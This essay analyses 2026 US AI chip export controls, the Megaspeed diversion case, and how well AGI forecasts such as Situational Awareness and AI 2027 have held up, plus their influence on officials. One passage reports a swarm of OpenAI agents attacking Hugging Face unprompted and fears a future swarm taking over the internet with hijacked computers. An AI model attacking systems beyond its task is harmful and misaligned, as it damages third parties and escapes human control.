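In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models. The letter controlled AI models themselves, as the Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights would have, but it applied to only one company. The H20 restriction had also begun with a notice to a single firm. Such notices can take effect quickly and, unlike rules, don't need a published explanation, so outsiders have less evidence of the government's motives.

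A restriction on a company's existing models can be justified by what those models can do now. For example, the concern that a foreign user could break into networks with a current model doesn't depend on predicting AGI. A forecast could still have affected how urgent the matter seemed, but the existence of the letter is not evidence that it did.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and allegedly diverted some of them to China. Chris McGuire describes the case in detail in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published on 5 December 2026. He was one of the officials behind the 2022 controls and wants stricter enforcement. Much of his account of the company's history comes from reporting by The New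 York Times.

In October 2023, Commerce extended the controls to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's owner transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore company, and four days after that, Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, tiny for a cloud provider. It still won a large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was, on paper, from Singapore.

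Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres can buy AI chips without a licence because the controls cover exports, not purchases inside the United States by Chinese-owned firms.

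Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a figure. McGuire considers that number the most important open question and sees at least a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia. Investigators have not yet established whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company.

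Articles from November differ on Huang's position at Nvidia because it changed twice that month. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November and named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. It reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, and he still held the post when he testified. The board has created a committee to oversee export compliance and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Trump had called for Huang's return. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its export control compliance.

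The uncertainty about Megaspeed also affects arguments about AI timelines, because any estimate of how far the controls have set China back depends on how many chips reached Chinese companies despite them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. After BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, this opinion still allowed a Chinese laboratory to train a model on the same chips in Malaysia.

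The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by requiring a licence for data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between sites. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds together the compute of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as one system. If a Chinese customer rents 400 chips of 21,000 TPP each at one site and 400 more at a linked site, each site supplies 8.4 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the total of 16.8 million is above it.

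Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", which is understandable given what BIS said in 2009 and 2014.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Under the rule, a future company like Megaspeed would need a licence to receive chips in Singapore, and Aivres would need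 one to send them there. Chinese-owned firms can still buy chips inside the United States.

BIS also tightened the January 2025 foundry rule, leaving chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show that their products are not restricted data-centre chips. McGuire says the earlier restrictions are meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung, but were not being fully enforced. Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

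An executive order had made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for AI, so the phrase's repeated use in the opening pages of the rule is not evidence of a forecast. In those pages, BIS describes the remote-access control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Its argument there depends on the belief that compute makes models more useful to an army or a spy agency, not on when AI will reach a particular level.

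The threshold also suggests that BIS was thinking about more than the largest training runs. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 2,400 Nvidia A100 chips, a tenth of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If BIS had only wanted to stop China from training the first AGI, it could have set the limit far higher. But someone worried about AGI might also choose a low limit, because it makes it harder for a laboratory to assemble a large amount of compute from many small rentals.

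The timing of the rule probably has more to do with Megaspeed than with any view of AI progress. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. But the House of Representatives had already passed a Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The scandal can explain why the administration acted in November, but not why people already wanted such a rule.

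The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. BIS normally writes export controls itself. The Treasury had led the 2025 trade talks with China, so trade may have influenced the drafting, though BIS mentioned only national security and the growth of cloud computing in its announcement.

Supporters described the rule in stronger terms than its text justifies. McGuire says it prohibited China from renting large quantities of restricted chips, but BIS can grant licences for such rentals. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That wording doesn't rule out sales of the H200, which is no longer among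 the most advanced. Moolenaar also said the rule would protect America's lead in "the AI race", but didn't say how long he expected the race to last.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

Congress has been trying to limit the president's freedom to bargain with chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act began in the House after the H200 decision as a bill to let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it reviews arms sales. As McGuire now describes it, the act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would, among other things, ban exports to China of all of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most capable type of DUV equipment.

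The ban's 18-month length is weak evidence of what its sponsors expect from AI. It might appeal to someone who expects AI to automate its own development in 2027, since it would cover the period that matters most, but chips also lose their value quickly, and legislators often accept a time limit in return for votes. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment on semiconductor controls with a more typical justification, in which Congress finds that applications such as AI "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power". The finding describes a change already under way and gives no date for its completion.

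Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Measures in the Senate bill don't always become law. The previous year's bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025. Neither the AI Overwatch Act nor the MATCH Act had become law by 5 December 2026, but McGuire thought Congress was likely to pass both by the end of the year.

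## What did the best-known essays forecast, and how have they fared?

The best-known essays on AGI and national security have so far predicted AI's abilities better than they have predicted government actions. Many of their predictions are for 2027 or 2028, so not all of them can be scored yet, but by December 2026 there was good evidence about which ones were on schedule.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

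OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about AGI and what it would mean for national security. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial interest in the future he described.

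In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expects such systems to do nearly every job that people can do remotely, though he says robotics may take longer.

His method is to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute behind leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which means roughly tripling. Better algorithms help in a similar way. If a new algorithm needs only a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance, a developer gains as much as from ten times more chips. Aschenbrenner therefore adds the two together and calls the total "effective compute". In orders of magnitude, his estimates are:

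| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | After GPT-4 (to the end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" forecasts a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective compute by 2027, or 100,000 times more. If GPT-4 took three months to train, he calculates, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

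His best guess of five orders of magnitude is higher than the trends he starts from would give. Half an order of magnitude a year from each source adds up to four over four years, or a factor of 10,000. To reach five, either algorithms must improve faster than before or someone must build a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls a cluster of that size plausible and thinks one costing tens of billions is very likely. The extra factor of ten matters because his forecast of AGI relies on a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which by his own figures took at least 4.5 orders of magnitude.

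The step from effective compute to ability is less rigorous. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size would produce models that outperform people with PhDs. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Scaling laws don't specify how much compute separates a student from a professor. He also expects large gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as giving models tools and letting them reason for longer before they answer. He leaves these gains out of the sum because they are hard to measure.

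Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the main danger to his forecast was a shortage of training data. Developers were running out of internet text, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out" if they found no way around the shortage. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected soon afterwards that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner thinks effective compute will grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, and that growth must then slow because spending on a single cluster can't go far beyond a trillion dollars. If AGI doesn't arrive within five to ten years, he writes, it may be a long way off. Someone who accepts this reasoning should become less confident that AGI is close if the early 2030s pass without it, instead of moving the predicted date back a year at a time.

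By late 2026, progress in software was roughly as fast as Aschenbrenner had expected. The evaluator METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued, models would reach four working weeks, or 160 hours, by about August 2027. Aschenbrenner predicted agents that could work on a problem independently for weeks by the end of 2027.

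OpenAI's figures for its own research are less impressive. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks roughly a tenth as long as the longest in METR's results. One likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have answers that are easy to check, while much real research doesn't.

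Aschenbrenner defined AGI as AI that can do the actual job of an AI researcher, so OpenAI's figures are the better test of his forecast. AI had not met his definition by late 2026, but his forecast runs to the end of 2027, and OpenAI's success rate on these tasks had doubled in seven months, from 23%.

### A government project by 2028

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner also predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says he is describing what will happen, not recommending it, although he also argues that every alternative is worse.

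His argument that AGI in 2027 would lead to the project depends on superintelligence. He thinks that once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow, and a lead of a few months might then decide a war. He argues that a start-up couldn't protect such a system from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command it alone, so officials who understood this would feel they had to take charge. The prediction therefore depends on AGI arriving in 2027, a very fast takeoff afterwards, and officials who recognise what is coming in time to act.

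His evidence about officials is mostly historical. In early 2020 the US government went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions within weeks. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, and after two slow years the government began a full-scale effort to build one. Because the government eventually acted in both cases, they don't show how often experts raise an alarm and get no such response.

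By December 2026 the project had not begun, and the leading American laboratories were still separate companies in fierce competition. The government had become more involved with them, for example by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models, but this regulation fell far short of a merger. The prediction still has two years to run. It may be hard to score even then, because Aschenbrenner says the arrangement need not be nationalisation and could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so a generous reader might count a large defence contract.

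### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years a few months at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. The team began with the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and started again whenever the result seemed implausible. They also used expert interviews and separate forecasts of compute, security and AI abilities. This method makes the forecast easy to check, because each step has a date, but it also makes the whole story unlikely to come true in detail, even if each step is reasonable.

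The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its models help it make algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027, a newer model triples the pace. In March, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is one part of research and the models are still weaker at deciding which experiments to run.

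China's actions drive most of the national security plot in "AI 2027". Export controls and a lack of state support leave China with about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best company is six months behind. In mid-2026 China's leader commits to AGI and starts merging the country's AI research around that company. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By May the president and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent.

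In the story, China's shortage of compute has left it with weaker models and slower progress in algorithms, which makes stealing the American weights more attractive. Chip controls could therefore limit China's computing power and still increase the risk that it gets the best American model, unless the laboratories also become much more secure.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario and concluded that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its predicted pace. They were grading their own work, but they reported clear failures. The largest was their prediction of public attention to AI, at least by the survey they had chosen. Another was their prediction of a national push in China, which they saw no sign of. They thought the scenario was about right on how far Chinese models trailed American ones, and that 12% was still a reasonable guess for China's share of compute.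 They called its account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", "very on-point". The scenario doesn't predict the theft until February 2027.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In their scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a fourfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in March 2027. They treat this as roughly a doubling of overall progress, because they attribute about half of past progress to algorithms and half to compute. On this measure, Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts it several months ahead.

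The pace matches the story's, but in the story it comes from an AI that has fully automated coding, and in August 2026 the forecasters still expected such a system to come later. Either AI can greatly speed up research before it replaces programmers, or the estimate of a doubling is too high.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before could be too high. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, using internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's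 earlier results may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

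The implications of a doubling depend on whether the gains build on each other. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if they do, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding gives the extrapolation some support, but a bottleneck that appears only when AI does most of the research would be hard to see in advance.

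### Dates that moved in both directions

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI progress, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 in the title because he still thought it the single most likely year. The two views are consistent because the median falls after the most likely year when many later years are also possible.

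In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. This compares the most likely year in the original forecast with a newer median, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo did say that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but he added that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

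Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that models were improving faster on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one.

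The faster trend has lasted longer than some expected. METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate was also 3.6 months.

By August the forecasters wanted a method that relied less on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland and colleagues turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then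 have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on numbers that are hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling every 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If uplift in August 2026 was only 1.04, the low end of what METR found in one study, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as a lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part in the study. He also suspects that Anthropic's employees exaggerate.

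The November update continued the shift towards earlier dates, forecasting that a still more demanding milestone would likely be reached in 2027. But since August, all these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The group now hopes for such a slowdown. In July 2026 it published a sequel that proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It based the proposal on timelines that had become shorter since January.

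### Amodei on chips and a lead by 2028

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model. He predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Like Aschenbrenner, he extrapolated from growing compute and improving algorithms. He guessed that better algorithms were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's rate.

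Many people took DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that chips mattered less than they had thought. Amodei replied that the company had produced roughly what the existing trend predicted, a model about as good as American ones seven to ten months older, for less money. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies use the same budget to build a smarter model.

Amodei's case for export controls followed from this. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. The date matters because controls have to keep China short of chips only until the critical period, which Amodei thought was one to two years away.

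The capability forecast runs to the end of 2027. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain", which is a weaker claim than saying it had passed them in almost everything. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still failing at many research tasks that take a person an afternoon.

The prediction about chips is hard to test using national totals. According to the CSIS projection, China already had millions of AI chips at the end of 2025, but as Harithas argued, the number that one laboratory can use at once matters more.

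Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, has a slightly later date and a more modest goal. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 but gives no probability. It expects scaling to continue and AI to do more of the building of new models. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster.

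Anthropic says US policy will determine which of the two happens. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Copying a model this way costs less than the theft in *AI 2027*, because the attacker doesn't need the weights. Anthropic considers the matter urgent because a lead in compute compounds, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner.

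The paper contains evidence that chips are holding China back. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named a lack of compute as a chief constraint. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models were only several months behind after more than three years of controls, which Anthropic attributes to talented researchers, loopholes and distillation. That may be right, but one could explain a gap of almost any size this way, by crediting the controls if it is large and blaming the loopholes if it is small. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* calls the company's position dogmatic and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

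Since May the US government has done part of what Anthropic wanted. The November rule on remote access covers the foreign data centres that Anthropic complained about in the paper. But exporters can still apply for licences to sell H200 chips to China, so policy in December 2026 did not fully match either scenario.

### Slower progress with the controls kept

By September 2026 Amodei worried less about whether powerful AI would come soon than about whether it would come too fast. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a more capable swarm could take over the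 entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

METR's findings support the claim about speed, with the uncertainty already described. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

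Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

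A simple calculation shows why someone might want both a slower pace and chip controls. Suppose American laboratories work at half speed for two years. They would make one year's normal progress and gain an extra year for safety work. If Chinese laboratories kept their usual speed, they would catch up by twelve months. An American lead of six months would be gone after one year, but a lead of 24 months would only shrink to twelve. Amodei's slowdown would therefore use up a lead about as long as the one Anthropic hoped for in May.

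The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese laboratories rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says, slower American releases would slow them down too, and the United States would need a smaller lead. It would also help if China agreed to slow down. Amodei says the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. That is far short of such an agreement, but it is more cooperation than *AI 2027* described between the two governments in early 2027.

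Anthropic sells AI, and much of what Amodei recommends would help the company. Chip controls and penalties for distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and forecasts of very powerful AI make its products sound more valuable. But the speed limits would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors. As one of the leading companies, it has a lot to lose from them, though it might also benefit if they stopped others from overtaking it. The best evidence of sincerity would be action that Anthropic takes alone and against its own interests. It let METR's evaluators in before any law required it to, but kept the right to redact what they published.

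## Did the essays change what officials believed or did?

At least one very senior official read one of the essays, but nobody has yet shown that an essay changed a government decision. In 2026, an AI model that was unusually good at finding software security flaws had a much clearer effect on officials than any published forecast.

### What would count as influence

The weakest useful evidence is that an official read an essay. It is stronger evidence if the official then repeated a claim found mainly in that essay. Repeating that AGI is near would show less, because people in the AI labs already believed that before the essays came out. A meeting with the author shows that the official spent time on the ideas, though officials also invite people they already agree with. The strongest evidence would be that an official changed a plan because of the essay.

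Dates alone rule out some claims of influence. In April 2024 Paul Triolo, a consultant who thinks AGI was the deeper motive for the chip controls, complained to Politico of a "weird obsession" with the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain an edge. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, disputed his view in *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* (2024), arguing that genius-level military AI could exist within five to ten years. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out two months after Triolo's complaint, so it can't have caused the obsession he described.

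The essay probably didn't prompt work on the AI Diffusion Rule either. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy under Biden, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the administration spent a year discussing the rule. BIS published it in January 2025, so the discussions probably began around January 2024. The essay could still have affected later drafts.

### Who read them

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025, near the end). Vance didn't name the paper, but Douthat's previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had come on to discuss *AI 2027* (Douthat, *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025).

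Vance doesn't seem to have accepted the paper's main forecast. He expected AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them, as he said cash machines had done for bank tellers. He agreed with Douthat that this was a slow pace of change compared with other people's predictions. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots.

He did share two concerns raised in *AI 2027*. He said people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, and he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might continue. But both ideas were common in Washington, so his remarks show that he read the paper, not that it gave him these concerns.

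The evidence about *Situational Awareness* is thinner. Fortune (2025) reported in a profile of Aschenbrenner that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter and former adviser, praised the essay on social media, but she held no government post at the time. Fortune also reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, and that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers. This would mean that policymakers both read the essay and met with him, but Fortune named no officials and relied on his friends, former colleagues, investors and Silicon Valley insiders.

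One AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom" from inside the labs and packaged it well. If so, his influence will be hard to detect, because an official who repeats his claims may have heard them from somebody at OpenAI.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now campaigns on AGI, thought in May 2025 that many people in Washington were still unaware that AGI could come soon or discounted the possibility (Beall 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He was speaking almost a year after *Situational Awareness* came out and about two months after *AI 2027*. He partly blamed people who worried about AI, including some in his audience, for once treating talking to Washington about AGI as an "info hazard" that might speed up the danger.

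Beall also said that many of the legislators, officials and industry figures he talked to had given up and thought it was too late to stop AGI. This and his complaint about ignorance could both be true, because people who agree to talk about AGI with a campaigner have probably thought about it more than most. He wanted action within 1,000 days, so he had a reason to stress both ignorance and despair.

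Beall's memory of the Pentagon in 2018 shows how readily officials themselves infer influence from books. He watched Xi Jinping's New Year speech from his office and noticed *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He says the Pentagon's leaders took this as a very clear sign of what was at stake. The book's presence is weaker evidence than Vance's remark, because it doesn't even show that Xi had read it.

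At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China, several members of Congress spoke of AGI or superintelligence. The witnesses included Beall and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Such references show that the idea had reached Congress, but members could have heard it from witnesses rather than read it in an essay.

### What the labs told the Biden White House

Ben Buchanan's March 2025 interview is the best public account of how a senior official came to expect very powerful AI. He told Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that while at the White House he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". He didn't credit any essay with convincing him, though he mentioned reading one by Dario Amodei about the benefits of AI and said there was a lot in it to agree with.

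The interview's title makes a stronger claim than Buchanan did. He defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, and said he wasn't sure the world would "quite see that" within about four years, though he expected something close to it.

Buchanan also said that the labs rarely lobbied him for particular policies. Instead, they told officials that powerful AI was coming much sooner than they thought and that the government should get ready. Klein says that people from AI labs and government had been telling him the same thing "independent of each other". They may have contacted him separately, but if the labs had been briefing the White House for years, their forecasts and those of officials were not independent evidence.

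The labs' most specific request was for electricity. Officials began to pay close attention to the power supply in late 2023, and in his last days in office Biden signed an executive order to speed up power and permits for data centres. This is a better example of influence on a decision than any involving an essay. Officials didn't need to believe in AGI to act on the request, though, because companies short of power would have made it anyway.

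On jobs, by contrast, officials expected a large change but did very little. They talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but Buchanan called this "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". He said any serious response would need Congress and that the problem would arrive after Biden's term. An official can therefore be persuaded that very powerful AI is close without changing policy.

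### Staff, fellowships and lobbying

Ideas about AGI also reached the government through people. Former CSET staff worked on the 2022 chip controls, and one of the officials involved, Tarun Chhabra, is now at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner worked at the FTX Future Fund before he joined OpenAI, alongside Avital Balwit, who is now Amodei's chief of staff. The fund was a charity tied to effective altruism, a movement influential in AI safety. An official who hears the same forecast from a think tank, a lab and an essay may be hearing from people who formed their views together.

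Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the funding drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms and toward distant catastrophes, which might also benefit the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it didn't promote particular policies. Fellows are in a good position to give senators the essays, but their placements alone don't show that any of them did so.

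David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, went much further in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted safety rules because they would hold back its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei published a long statement rejecting what he called inaccurate claims. Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". The next month Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which the headline of *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) summed up as a $1 billion plot. Sacks counts former Biden officials as part of it, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

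There is some truth to the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic has funded a political group that backs candidates who want tighter AI rules, and several people who shaped Biden's policy knew one another through the same institutions. But Buchanan's account doesn't fit the charge. He said the closest the Biden White House came to regulation was requiring the top labs to share their safety test results. The labs hadn't known the requirement was coming, and not all of them were pleased.

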